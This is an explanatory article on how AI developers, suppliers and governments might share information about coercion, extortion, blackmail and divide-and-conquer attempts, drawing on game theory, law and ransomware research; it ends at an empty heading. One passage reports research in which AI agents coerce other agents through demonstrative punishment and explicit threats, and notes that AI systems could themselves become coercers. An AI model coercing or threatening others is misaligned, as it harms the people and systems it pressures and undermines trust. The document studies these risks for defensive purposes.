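# Information sharing among AI developers and governments about coercion and extortion attempts

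## What coercion, extortion and attempts to split a group are

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold things that other people want: the models themselves, the private conversations of many users, and the power to decide what a model will refuse to do. Someone who wants one of these things can try to buy it, steal it, or get it by threatening the company. In information sharing about coercion, developers, their suppliers and governments tell one another who has threatened them, what the threatener wanted and what happened next, so that the next target is prepared for the same demand. Most of the vocabulary for these threats comes from older fields, chiefly Cold War strategy, moral philosophy and criminal law, which sometimes use different words for the same thing.

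### Coercion, warnings and offers

Coercion means getting someone to act, or not to act, by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. The coercer makes the threat and the target receives it. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work in the 1960s shaped the modern theory, distinguished coercion from what he called brute force. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, a guide to Schelling's terms for military readers, explains that the difference lies in who decides the outcome. A coercer needs the target to make a choice, while a party that uses brute force takes what it wants. Schelling's purest example of coercion is hostage-taking, in which a captor who kills the hostage has nothing left to bargain with.

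A coercer may want the target to hold back ("do not release that model") or to do something ("hand over the weights", the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Schelling called the first kind of threat deterrence and coined the word compellence for the second. Biddle reports that the political scientist Alexander Downes reviewed five empirical studies and put the success rate of compellence at about 35 percent. Those studies concern states, so the figure is weak evidence of how often ransom gangs get paid, but it does count against the assumption that a serious threat normally works.

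The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the most influential definition of coercion in 1969. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's simplified version, P coerces Q if P, wanting to keep Q from doing something, tells Q that doing it will bring a consequence that makes it less attractive than holding back, and Q believes this and holds back at least partly to avoid that consequence. On this account, a threat that fails is only attempted coercion. Some philosophers object, partly because whether a threat succeeds may depend only on the target's mood that day. A threat that one company ignores may frighten another, so a useful reporting system has to record failed attempts as well as successful ones.

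Threats also need to be distinguished from offers. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the usual test: a threat is a proposal to make people worse off if they do not comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both depend on a point of comparison, which Nozick called the baseline. He saw that it could be either what would normally happen or what morally ought to happen. In his example, a slave owner who beats a slave every morning promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with the usual morning, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat another person. The two baselines give the same answer in most cases, but they give different answers in some of the hardest ones involving AI companies.

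A threat differs from a warning. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) defines a threat as saying you will do something that you would plainly prefer not to do when the time came. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, because you would want to call them anyway, whereas telling the trespasser that you will shoot is a threat. This makes threats hard to believe, which Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, treats as the threatener's main difficulty. He lists four ways around it: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up something to forfeit if one backs down, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and seeming (or being) irrational.

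Schelling's line between threats and warnings is too strict for everyday use. A gang that has stolen a company's files may lose nothing by publishing them, and may gain by frightening its next victim, but most people would still call its message a threat. A more practical test is whether the speaker is using control over the harm to get something. By this test, an engineer who writes that a flaw will let attackers in is warning the company, while someone who writes "pay me or I let them in" is threatening it.

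### Extortion, blackmail and splitting

Extortion is coercion in which the threatener demands something of value, such as money, data, access or a change of policy. For example, an attacker might demand money to stop an attack on a company's servers. Blackmail is extortion in which the threatened harm is the release of information, such as a company's stolen emails.

The law often draws these lines elsewhere. In *Sekhar v. United States* (2013), the US Supreme Court considered threats against the top lawyer to the New York State Comptroller, who chooses the state pension fund's investments. The lawyer had advised against investing in a fund run by a certain firm. Anonymous emails then demanded that the lawyer recommend the investment, and threatened otherwise to tell the lawyer's wife, government officials and the media about an alleged affair. A jury convicted a partner in the firm of attempted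 extortion. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the federal statute, the Hobbs Act, covers only the obtaining of property, which must be transferable from one person to another. Nobody can take possession of someone else's recommendation, so the court held that forcing a person to give one is coercion, not extortion.

By the broader definition above, the emails were both extortion and blackmail. The difference matters because many of the things a coercer might want from an AI developer, such as a weaker safeguard or a delayed release, are more like that recommendation than like money. In England and Wales, "blackmail" has a much broader meaning. Under the *Theft Act 1968*, it is making an unwarranted demand with menaces, with a view to gain or with intent to cause loss. The nature of the act demanded is immaterial, and the threat need not involve a secret. British and American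 officials could therefore classify the same email as different crimes.

A splitting attempt is a set of separate threats or offers to members of a group, meant to keep them from acting together. Suppose a coercer tells each of three developers that the other two have already agreed to drop a safeguard, and that the last to agree will suffer for it. Each may give in to avoid being last, even if all three would have refused together. The trick depends on the absence of common knowledge, the state in which everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on. A splitting attempt can also be made without coercion, for example by offering a generous contract to the first member who stops cooperating with the others.

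One legal text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), comes close to addressing this. It deals with foreign states that use trade or investment measures to force the Union or a member state to change a decision. In judging a case, EU institutions must consider whether the foreign state has a pattern of such interference, including against other countries. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must also consult or cooperate with any other country facing the same or similar pressure, where appropriate by sharing information. The regulation protects states, not companies, so it is only evidence of how such sharing could work.

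### Who threatens, and whom

Coercers can be criminals, states or AI systems, with some overlap. Criminals mostly want money. States may want technology, access to systems or a change of policy, and they can use laws and markets as threats as well as hacking. AI systems are the newest kind of coercer, and may act for a person or, in principle, pursue goals of their own.

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe coercion and extortion as one way advanced AI could cause conflict. Threats might target people directly, for example when someone uses AI surveillance tools to find private information and threatens to reveal it. They might also target AI systems that act for people, for example through a hack that limits a system's computing resources. Hammond and colleagues argue that if AI improves attack faster than defense, such conflict could take fewer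 resources, become more common and perhaps be harder to detect. They add that an AI agent able to bind itself to a course of action could use that ability to make its threats believable, but also to resist threats from others, much as some governments refuse to negotiate with terrorists.

AI systems can already produce recognizable threats in situations set up by researchers. In the coercion experiments of *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one AI agent tries to get another to approve something. The most common technique, punishing the other agent as a demonstration, appeared in 65% of the coercion transcripts. Explicit conditional threats ("do this or else"), as defined above, appeared in only 54%, and some models never used them while others used them in nearly all of their transcripts. These experiments were staged between AI agents and didn't involve anyone coercing a developer, but they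 suggest that a threat from an AI system may not come with a clearly stated demand.

Each of the possible targets has something worth extorting:

- **Developers** have model weights, unreleased research, user data and control over their models' rules.
- **Their staff** have passwords and inside knowledge, and families and secrets that a coercer can use against them.
- **Suppliers** of chips, cloud computing or data have capacity that developers cannot do without, and sometimes a way into developers' systems.
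- **Governments** have confidential findings about AI models, and the power to regulate, license and buy.
- **Partners**, such as outside safety testers and large customers, have early access to models and results that a developer may want to keep private.

### Four cases that test the definitions

Suppose a rival company sends millions of queries to a developer's model and trains a copy on the answers. This is theft, at least in the loose sense of taking without permission, but it is not coercion, because the copier demands nothing and the developer has no choice to make. It is brute force in Schelling's sense. Kiener notes that some legal writers count physical force as coercion, but they mean force that controls a person, such as imprisonment, and copying a model controls nobody. It would become coercion if the copier then asked for money not to publish the copy.

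A security researcher who has found a serious flaw in a model may want payment before describing it. People disagree about whether this is a threat because they disagree about the baseline. If the researcher owes the developer nothing, silence leaves the developer where it already was, and the proposal is an offer to sell. If anyone who finds a dangerous flaw has a duty to disclose it, silence leaves the developer worse off than it ought to be, and the same proposal starts to look like a threat. The philosopher Joel Feinberg would count even an offer as coercive if it leaves the recipient no choice but to comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence.

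American law is somewhat clearer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Hobbs Act -- Extortion By Force, Violence, Or Fear*, asking for money in return for help, with no threat of economic harm, is not extortion by fear. A researcher who writes "Pay me or I publish the flaw" does make such a threat. Even then, courts disagree about whether a lawful claim to the money is a defense for people who use economic fear in a commercial dispute. The researcher's exact wording therefore matters a great deal, because a paraphrase can omit the part that decides the case.

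In the third case, a large customer threatens to end its contract unless the developer lowers its prices or changes its rules. Most people would call this hard bargaining if the contract allows the customer to leave. English courts considered a similar threat in *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd*. The airline pressed a small travel agency to give up its claims to unpaid commission by threatening not to enter a new contract. The airline had no duty to offer one, but the agency could not survive without it. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, the court found "hard-nosed commercial negotiation" that exploited a monopoly, but no duress, meaning pressure improper enough to undo an agreement. The UK Supreme Court described the boundaries of duress by lawful acts as not fixed, but urged caution in extending it to dealings between companies.

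Philosophers also disagree about whether a legitimate threat can be coercive. On what Kiener calls moralized views, only an illegitimate proposal can coerce, so "do your job or I will fire you" does not. Others think legitimacy is irrelevant. When a police officer says "drop the gun or I will shoot", that is surely coercion, though it may be entirely justified. The plain definition used above fits the second view, and it covers a customer's threat to leave because losing the customer makes the developer worse off. If developers applied it literally, however, they would report many ordinary sales calls. It is sensible to leave ordinary commercial pressure out of the reports unless the customer threatens something unlawful or seems to be playing several developers against each other.

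The most contested case is a government threatening a company with a legal penalty unless it changes its terms, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models shows. Lawful orders, such as tax notices, also carry penalties for noncompliance, so the threat of a penalty is not enough to make a demand extortion. Reporting a crime to the police is legitimate, but threatening to report it unless the criminal joins your medical trial is blackmail, because the report has no proper connection with the demand. Similarly, a government may be entitled to impose a penalty but misuse it to win contract terms unrelated to the penalty's purpose. Under the European Union rules, it also matters how severe the measure is, whether it rests on an internationally recognized legitimate concern, and whether the state first tried in good faith to settle the matter. Those rules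 govern pressure between states, so they can only guide judgment about a government and a company. The two sides may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to call the threat coercion or extortion, so a report should set out the facts and mark the label as disputed.

### Sharing, reporting and response

A company that has received a threat can use what it knows in several ways, which people often confuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, distinguishes three in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026). Information sharing is a continuing exchange of knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and others, usually voluntary and in several directions. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority that a particular event has happened, often because a law requires it. Incident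 response means containing the damage and recovering from it, and is led mainly by the affected company.

Suppose a developer receives an email from someone who claims to have its model weights and demands payment within three days. Its security team checks the claim and fixes any vulnerability it finds, which is response. Its lawyers notify a regulator if the theft is real and the law covers it, which is reporting. Someone also tells other developers what the email said and how the sender made contact, which is sharing. If the claim is a bluff, the law may not require the company to report anything, but other developers would still want to know about it because they may get the same email next.

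The Frontier Model Forum thinks near-misses and early signals suit voluntary sharing better than formal reporting. It also warns against systems in which telling peers something automatically triggers a duty to tell a regulator, because companies will then share less. This prediction is plausible, although it comes from a body whose members would bear the duty. A duty to report also does not by itself provide the staff or skill to respond.

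In cybersecurity, a "threat" usually means a danger or an attacker, not a demand backed by the prospect of harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* uses the word in the security sense, for attempts to gain unauthorized access to AI models or to manipulate them. That would probably include a demand that an employee hand over a password, but it might not include a demand that a company change its policy to keep its chief executive's secrets out of the newspapers.

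### What a useful report of a threat contains

Nozick's conditions are a good starting outline because they cover what the coercer wants, what will happen if the target refuses, and why the target should believe the threat. A report that others can act on needs at least five things.

- **The demand.** The report should give the exact words where possible, along with the threatened harm. As the researcher's case shows, one clause can turn an offer into a threat. If the coercer has stated no demand, the report should say so and not guess at one.
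- **The deadline.** This tells the recipients how long they have to check the claim and coordinate. It should include the time zone and any later extension, because a deadline that keeps moving is itself evidence about how serious the coercer is.
- **The evidence that the coercer can do it.** A sample of stolen files proves more than a boast, though it may not prove that the coercer has everything claimed. Ability is also only half of the question. Ellsberg's four techniques suggest looking for signs of will as well, such as a public commitment that the coercer would find embarrassing to abandon.
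- **The channel.** The account, address or phone number that the coercer used can lead back to a person. In the New York pension case, investigators traced some of the anonymous emails to the sender's home computer and others to the firm's offices.
- **Whether the coercer has approached others.** The target often cannot know this, but it can pass on whatever the coercer said about other companies. Those companies can then say whether it is true, and a splitting attempt that rests on a false claim about them may fall apart at that point.

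## Why victims keep quiet and what sharing changes

A company that receives a threat may have good reasons to tell nobody. Talking could bring lawsuits, questions from regulators and worried customers, and the coercer may have demanded silence. But silence also helps the coercer. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019), a study of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, predicts that attacks will succeed more often when the mass media don't notice them, because victims then get less help and advice.

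The argument for speaking up goes like this:

1. A threat works through what the target believes will happen.
2. A lone target knows less than the coercer about what will happen.
3. A target that pays helps to fund attempts on others, and gives coercers a reason to make them.
4. So if targets pool what they know, threats should earn less.

The first premise is sound, and the next two are mostly true. The conclusion can still be wrong, because sharing accurate information about coercers also builds the reputation of those who keep their word.

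### How a threat depends on belief

Ellsberg's lecture on blackmail describes a game in which the victim resists or complies, and the threatener then accepts the result or punishes the victim. The victim has to guess the threatener's response before choosing. Suppose a leak would cost a company $3 million and the coercer wants $1 million. If the company trusts that payment would end the matter, it should pay only if it thinks the chance of a leak after refusing is above one in three. A coercer can succeed just by raising that estimate. Ellsberg called successful blackmail an art because he thought such estimates were so subjective.

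The target also needs to believe that complying will help. Schelling shows that some threats work only when a promise comes with them, since a target that expects to suffer either way has no reason to give in. For example, a government that wants spies to come forward must promise them immunity as well as threaten to hunt them down.

These two beliefs fit into one rule. Let *L* be the loss from a leak, *D* the demand, *r* the chance of a leak if the target refuses and *p* the chance if it pays. For a target that cares only about its own expected costs, paying makes sense when (*r* − *p*) × *L* is greater than *D*. With the figures above, the reduction in the chance of a leak, *r* − *p*, has to be more than one third.

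The size of the demand depends on belief too. In the model of Selten (1976), in *A simple game model of kidnapping*, a kidnapper names a ransom and the family offers all or part of it. If the offer falls short, the kidnapper may kill the hostage out of anger, even though this gains nothing. The chance of this is *a* × (1 − offer/demand), so *a* is the risk the family runs by offering nothing. Otherwise the kidnapper takes the money and releases the hostage. Working backwards from the last move, Selten found that the most profitable demand is

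*D* = *a*/(1 + *a*) × *W*/(1 − *q*)

where *W* is what losing the hostage would cost the family and *q* is the chance that the police catch the kidnapper and return the ransom.

If the hostage is instead data worth $3 million to a company, and the police catch nobody, the best demand is $1 million when *a* is 0.5 and $500,000 when *a* is 0.2. If *a* is zero, the kidnapper can't get anything, because everyone knows the kidnapper would accept any offer above nothing. Cartwright and colleagues stress that what matters is the victim's perception of *a*, and sharing helps most clearly by informing that perception. If a gang has accepted half price from one company, or done nothing after another refused, the next target can bargain harder once it knows. A record of the gang punishing refusals would have the opposite effect.

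Telling the police may raise the ransom. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017) point out in *Kidnapping model* that the ransom in Selten's model rises with the chance of capture, because the family is more willing to pay money it may get back. If the police catch one kidnapper in five, the $1 million demand becomes $1.25 million. The kidnapper's expected ransom income is still $1 million, so only the punishment discourages the crime.

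### What a lone target does not know

Victims and coercers each lack information about the other. *Should the Ransomware be Paid?* (2020) models a victim who does not know what the hacker will do after payment and a hacker who does not know how much the victim values the files. But the coercer can often reduce its uncertainty. It can read what it has stolen, and it may have dealt with dozens of victims, while most victims have never dealt with it before.

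The company in the earlier example faces a $3 million leak and a $1 million demand. If refusing to pay makes the leak certain, its decision depends on how often it thinks the gang leaks anyway after payment.

| Believed chance of a leak after payment | Expected loss that payment averts | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $1.8 million | Pay |
| 80% | $0.6 million | Refuse |
| 10% | $2.7 million | Pay |

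Suppose the company guesses there is a 40% chance that the gang will break its promise after being paid, and so would pay. If shared records raise that estimate to 80%, the company refuses, as supporters of sharing hope. If they lower it to 10%, the company pays with more confidence and the gang could have asked for more than twice as much, so sharing strengthens an extortionist who keeps promises.

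These effects can cancel out. Imagine seven gangs, four of which leak 10% of the time after payment and three 80% of the time. The average leak rate is 40%, so a company that cannot tell the gangs apart will pay any of them up to $1.8 million. If records identify each gang, the reliable ones can charge up to $2.7 million and the unreliable ones only $0.6 million, but the average maximum is still $1.8 million. Sharing would cut the total only if gangs were slow to change their prices or if victims had been too trusting. For instance, if every gang kept asking for $1 million, the three unreliable ones would stop getting paid.

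Over time, records also change how gangs behave. *Ransomware and Reputation* (Cartwright and Cartwright, 2019) models a gang that attacks one victim after another and has to spend something to return each victim's files. If victims judge all gangs as a group, a gang gains nothing by returning files, so it takes the money and returns nothing. Victims who understand this stop paying. If a single broken promise permanently ruins a gang's reputation, returning files is more profitable even for a very impatient gang. In one example, a gang should return files as long as it values a dollar from the next victim at more than about two cents today.

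A gang's behavior also depends on how victims read its record. In the same model, a gang should always return the files if each victim looks only at how it treated the last victim who paid. If victims average over a long history, the gang can cheat some of them without much harm to its reputation. So a database that reports long-run averages makes it easier for gangs to cheat sometimes, while one that highlights the latest broken promise gives them a reason to keep their promises. It is not obvious which is better, because a company about to pay wants an honest gang, but everyone the gang might attack later would be safer if nobody trusted it.

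*Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) models a rational victim who does not pay unless there is a working system for tracking attackers' reputations. With an accurate system, the victim pays as long as the final price is below both the value of the data and the most the victim is prepared to pay. The paper suggests that authorities or insurers could maintain such a system. If the model is right, doing so would help extortionists get paid.

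Cartwright and Cartwright recommend that the police advertise a gang's bad reputation. A sharing body could do the same by telling everyone when extortionists break their promises. It would give the full record only to a company deciding whether to pay. This seems a reasonable compromise, though companies might trust the body less if they felt it was steering them.

The record needs to include what the victim did as well as how the extortion attempt ended. Cartwright and colleagues note that victims on web forums tend to say only that their files were destroyed. That could mean they refused to pay, offered too little, or paid but the decryption failed. These cases should lead the next victim to different decisions.

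All these models also fit extortion over locked files better than extortion over stolen secrets. A victim who buys a decryption key soon learns whether it works. A promise not to publish secrets has no end date, so a victim can report only that the gang has not broken it yet.

### Who bears the cost of a payment

Each ransom payment encourages more attacks, both on the payer and on others. *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks* treats the harm to others as an externality, meaning that it falls on people who had no part in the decision to pay. Governments that deal with hostage-takers face a milder form of this problem. As Cartwright and colleagues observe, the same government is the victim every time, so it has reason to consider the future consequences of giving in. Because ransomware hits a different firm each time, each firm can leave those consequences to the firms attacked later.

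Suppose a $1 million ransom payment by one of five developers adds $1 million to the group's expected losses from later attacks, spread evenly among them. At the 40% leak rate, paying averts $1.8 million in losses. It costs the victim $1.2 million (the ransom plus its share of the later losses), so the victim pays. But the total cost to the five developers is $2 million, so as a group they would be better off if the victim refused.

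Sharing information does not by itself stop victims from paying, because a victim may know that paying harms the others. Preventing such payments takes an agreement to refuse together or some outside rule. Frontier developers are better placed than most ransomware victims because there are only a few of them, so each is likely to face the consequences of its own payment. In the essay *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann makes the general point that giving in can cost much more than the sum demanded, because it invites further threats.

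A developer can concede to a threat without paying, for example by weakening a safeguard. This gives the coercer no money for the next attempt, but it shows that threats work and may make the next attack easier.

### Pledges to refuse, and coercers who do not mind

If paying invites more threats, a victim could pledge in advance never to pay, but the pledge would have to hold in a real crisis. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used game theory to examine when a government would want to bind itself to such a pledge. *Terrorism and game theory* (2003) explains that a government may regret its pledge once terrorists hold a sufficiently important hostage, because refusing may then be worse than giving in. Terrorists who foresee this have less reason to believe the pledge.

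The weights of a developer's best model could be such a hostage. Even in the smaller example, a company that faces a reliable gang (one that leaks 10% of the time after payment) expects to lose $1.3 million by paying and $3 million by refusing. Its board will be tempted to drop a "never pay" policy unless the policy saves more than $1.7 million by preventing future threats.

Baumann suggests that a company make its pledge more believable by announcing it publicly, so that it would lose credibility by giving in. Schelling stresses that a target has to show its resolve before the coercer is committed to the threat, because refusing to give in after that may only bring on the harm. He also notes that a potential target can make itself hard to reach, since an extortionist cannot threaten someone who gets no messages. A company can't cut itself off like that, but it can deny individual employees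 the power to pay or to hand over data, and make that policy known.

Shared records could make pledges to refuse demands more credible, because a history of refusals is better evidence than a press release. A confidential exchange may help developers decide how to respond, but it will not deter coercers who don't know about it. Publishing the number of refusals each year, without names, might help deter them.

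However, news of a refusal can also help the coercer. The forum post *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* imagines one extortionist with twenty targets. The extortionist may want one of them to resist, because carrying out a single threat keeps the other nineteen in line. A sharing network that tells the nineteen what happened would then make the extortionist's threats more effective. The incentives reverse when one target faces many extortionists, because giving in would attract more of them and none has other targets to impress. The post concedes that behavior is hard to predict when there are many on both sides. AI developers are somewhere in between, since there are few of them and many possible coercers. That makes refusal more promising for them than for the twenty targets, although a coercer who plans to threaten the whole industry would still have a reason to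 make an example of one developer.

Some coercers care little about being paid. *Should the Ransomware be Paid?* includes a type of hacker who has little interest in the ransom and will not respond even if the victim pays. *Terrorism and game theory* describes fanatical groups that may attack even when they expect the government to refuse, because a failed mission can still advertise their cause or make martyrs. Cartwright and colleagues find it hard to see what a ransomware gang could gain without a ransom. Other motives are easier to imagine when the target is an AI developer, since a coercer might want to embarrass the company or force it to withdraw a model. Information about such a coercer can save a target from paying for nothing, but it will not deter the coercer, and if it becomes public it may provide the publicity the coercer wanted.

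### Why companies would rather read reports than write them

Even if everyone gains from sharing, each company gains most by letting the others share. *Duopoly insurers' incentives for data quality under a mandatory cyber data sharing* (2023) cites two game-theory studies, from 2003 and 2005, which found that sharing security information can benefit firms but can also lead to free riding, in which firms use others' information and contribute none. Suppose a report costs the company that writes it $50,000, mostly in lawyers' time, and is worth $20,000 to each of ten other companies. Together the companies gain $150,000, but the one that wrote the report loses $50,000. Baumann describes work against extortion in general as a public good of this kind, and expects those most vulnerable to threats to contribute the most.

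*Shall we collaborate?* (2016), which models the costs and benefits of sharing security information, describes two remedies from earlier work: reciprocity (those who give also receive) and regulation. But if a sharing group shuts out a company that never contributes, that company is more likely to fall for a bluff and pay, which encourages attacks on everyone else. Regulation can make a company file a report, but ensuring that the report is useful is harder.

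The same paper also reports that the burden of disclosure is one of the main drawbacks of sharing. A company that has received a threat may have to admit that someone got into its systems, and may give material to anyone who wants to sue. The shame is probably worst for companies that paid, but they are also the only victims that know whether the gang kept its promise, which is what the next target most needs to know.

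Companies also have reason to hesitate because criminals could use the reports. Cartwright and colleagues warn that a criminal may get data on what past victims paid, and will earn more the better it can guess what each victim would pay. Suppose one company in ten has $3 million at stake and the rest have $600,000. Under Selten's formula, with *a* at 0.5 and no chance of capture, a gang that can't tell the two kinds apart does best by asking everyone for $200,000. With a leaked list, it can ask the first kind for $1 million and still get $200,000 from the others, which raises its average income per attack by 40%, to $280,000. A shared record should therefore keep names separate from amounts, and should include names only if someone needs them.

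### Blackmail

Blackmail is the hardest case because the threatened harm is disclosure, and a report is a small disclosure. Suppose a company shares a secret with ten trusted recipients, each with a 1% chance of leaking it, and a leak would cost the company $3 million. The chance of at least one leak is nearly 10%, so the report has an expected cost of almost $290,000 before it has helped anyone. Leaving out the secret does not fully solve this, because anyone who learns of the blackmail will know there is a secret to find.

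Schelling mentions a general defense against threats, which is to do the harmful thing yourself before anyone threatens to do it. Against blackmail, that means publishing the secret first. This can work well for an embarrassing test result or an internal dispute. It does not work when the secret belongs to someone else, as with users' private conversations, because the company would be causing the harm it wants to prevent.

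Employees are in a worse position than companies. An engineer being blackmailed over a debt or an affair may be most afraid of their employer finding out. If the engineer keeps quiet, the company won't know that an insider is under pressure. It would help if employees could report blackmail to someone outside their chain of command and were promised that they wouldn't be fired just for asking for help.

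Silence also distorts the record. Suppose 100 companies pay a blackmailer, who publishes 40 of the secrets anyway. Those 40 cases are public, but perhaps only 10 of the other 60 companies report theirs. The record then contains 40 leaks in 50 cases, a rate of 80%, when the true rate is 40%. Now suppose another company faces a $1 million demand and would lose $3 million if its secret leaked, which is certain if it refuses. At the recorded rate, paying would cost $3.4 million on average, so the company refuses and loses $3 million. At the true rate, paying would have cost $2.2 million on average. The error therefore costs the company an average of $800,000, though it also hurts blackmailers, which may be good for everyone else.

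One partial remedy is for the target to report the blackmail without revealing the secret, which other companies don't need to know. Besides the usual details of the demand and the channel, they need to know how the blackmailer got the secret, what the target did and whether anything has leaked since. But the best evidence of a blackmailer's ability is usually a sample of the stolen material, which the target can't pass on. In an industry with few companies, the remaining details may also be enough to identify the target.

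Companies can also use an intermediary, such as a law firm, an insurer or a public body. It can remove names, combine several reports and delay them until they no longer point to one company. It could also keep a report private until a second company describes the same sender, then put the two in touch if both agree. The intermediary can periodically ask companies whose secrets are still safe to confirm that they are, which would correct some of the distortion in the record.

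An intermediary that holds many companies' secrets is an excellent target for blackmail, so it should collect as little as it can. It may also have interests of its own. Insurers, for example, compete with one another, and *Duopoly insurers' incentives for data quality under a mandatory cyber data sharing* notes that game theorists had not formally studied information sharing among them before. If the companies share directly, they can protect themselves in a way that Schelling describes. A prisoner who wants to convince his kidnapper that he will keep quiet after his release might confess to something the kidnapper could use against him. Similarly, if each company has told the others something embarrassing, any company that leaks risks having its own secret exposed. This works best if they all have about the same amount to hide.

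## Separate pressure on rival developers

A company that keeps quiet about a threat leaves the coercer free to describe how other companies are behaving. This matters most when several companies receive the same demand, because each company's best response depends on what the others do, and the coercer may be the only one talking to all of them.

Approaching the companies separately also makes threats easier to carry out. A buyer who threatens to drop every supplier at once is hard to believe, because doing so would badly hurt the buyer. Once one supplier has accepted its terms, the buyer can drop another with little harm to itself. The coercer can also pay one company to give in, then use that company's surrender to frighten the rest.

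### A game with three firms

Suppose a coercer tells three developers to remove a safeguard, and each must answer without knowing what the others will do. Yielding costs a firm $4 million in lost trust. If all three refuse, the coercer backs down and nobody loses anything. If at least one yields, the coercer punishes every firm that refused, costing each $10 million.

| What the other two firms do | Result of refusing | Result of yielding |
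|---|---|---|
| Both refuse | $0 | −$4 million |
| At least one yields | −$10 million | −$4 million |

A firm should refuse if it expects both others to refuse, and yield if it expects either of them to yield. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which all three firms refuse and one in which all three yield. Game theorists call these outcomes Nash equilibria because no firm can do better by changing only its own answer. All three firms prefer all refusing to all yielding, but that doesn't guarantee that they will refuse.

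Refusing is worth the risk if a firm thinks the chance that both others will refuse is above 60%, because its expected loss is then less than $4 million. If the rivals decide independently, it needs to think each of them is at least 78% likely to refuse. Resistance that depends on every firm refusing is more fragile in a larger group, because with five firms, each would need to be about 88% sure of each of the other four.

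Suppose each of three firms will refuse a coercer's demand only if it thinks both rivals will probably refuse too. Each firm starts out believing that each rival is 90% likely to refuse, which puts the chance that both will at 81%, so it refuses. The coercer then tells each firm privately, and falsely, that the others are wavering. If that lowers the estimate for each rival to 70%, the chance that both will refuse falls to 49%, and all three firms yield.

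Sharing positions in private may not stop three firms from giving in, even if all of them want to refuse and each knows that the others do. Suppose each firm learns from a trusted source that both rivals want to refuse, but doesn't know whether they have learned the same about it. Firm B will refuse only if it expects A and C to refuse, and A can't tell what B expects. If A thinks each rival has a 30% chance of having missed the news and yielding out of fear, the chance that both hold out is again 49%.

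Common knowledge removes this doubt. If each firm states its position on a joint call, every firm knows what the others have heard. A firm that expects the others to refuse does best by refusing, so the firms don't need to trust one another's principles. No firm in this game gains by lying about its plans, because yielding costs it $4 million whatever the others do.

Competition can undo this. Suppose a firm that yields alone gains $6 million of business from its two punished rivals. It ends up $2 million ahead, compared with zero if it had refused with them. Refusing together is then no longer stable, however well the firms know each other's positions, and a firm that plans to yield has a reason to promise to refuse. AI developers compete for the same customers, so this seriously limits what talking can achieve.

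A coercer can create the same problem with money. If it pays one firm slightly more than $4 million to yield, that firm comes out ahead, and the other two yield for nothing to avoid punishment. The coercer gets three concessions for the price of one. The unpaid firms lose $8 million between them, so if they knew of the offer they could spend up to that much to keep the first firm on their side. The coercer would then have to offer more than $12 million, the full cost of all three concessions. (Antitrust law limits what rivals may agree, so this remedy may not be available.)

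### Theory and experiments

*Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) describes this pattern in ordinary markets. A dominant seller wants to keep out a competitor that needs a minimum number of customers to survive. If enough buyers sign exclusive contracts with the seller, the competitor stays away and everyone pays more. But a buyer who expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing too, so the seller may have to pay buyers very little to sign. Segal and Whinston (2000) later showed that a seller who can make different offers to different buyers can keep the competitor out even if buyers don't expect the others to sign, by paying some of them well and exploiting the rest.

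Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) applies similar reasoning to rulers. A ruler who needs the support of only one of two groups can rob one and share the proceeds with the other. The groups could stop this by resisting together, but they may disagree about what counts as an abuse. Weingast argues that a constitution helps by marking limits that both groups recognize, so each can expect the other to resist when the ruler crosses one. By the same logic, developers could more easily resist together if they had said beforehand which demands they would all refuse.

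*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models a conflict as a series of battles. One side has *m* parts, and the other has *n* parts and *s* times the total strength. Splitting a side also splits its strength, so the first side wins each battle with probability 1/(1 + *sm*/*n*). The battles continue until one side has lost all its ground. Against an undivided opponent twice as strong, a united group wins the conflict one time in three, while a group split into three parts wins it about one time in six. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best against any sufficiently strong opponent.

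In Park and Tegmark's model, people must give something up at the start to unite, so they join only if the better chance of winning is worth it. In this example, victory would have to be worth about six times what they give up. People who care little about the future, or who think resistance is futile, will stay out. Park and Tegmark had in mind workers whose jobs AI replaces, and they argue that those already affected need the others to see that they will be affected too. The model might also apply to AI companies under pressure, but it assumes that a group's strength is the sum of its members' strengths, which is doubtful when one company may have the only product the coercer wants.

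Laboratory experiments give some support to the idea that communication between targets helps. *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (Cason and Mui, 2007) used a game close to Weingast's, in which a leader could take money from both, one or neither of two other players, and only joint resistance could defeat the attempt. Without communication, leaders left both players alone 7% of the time. When the two players could tell each other whether they meant to resist, this rose to between 25% and 37%, depending on whether the messages came before or after the leader's choice. The messages were not binding, so standard theory predicted no such effect in a game played once.

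Most leaders still took money. Players wrote different messages when the leader could read them, and leaders used those messages to decide whom to target. Exchanging positions publicly therefore has a drawback that exchanging them confidentially does not.

Landeo and Spier (2009) tested the market version in an experiment also titled *Naked Exclusion*. Participants played a seller and the buyers to whom it offered exclusive contracts. When the seller had to treat all the buyers alike, letting the buyers talk beforehand made the contracts less effective at keeping the competitor out. It also led sellers to offer better terms, so communication can help a group even when it fails to stop the coercer. Both experiments used small sums and participants who were not business rivals, so they probably overstate how much communication would help AI companies.

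### The Pentagon and Anthropic

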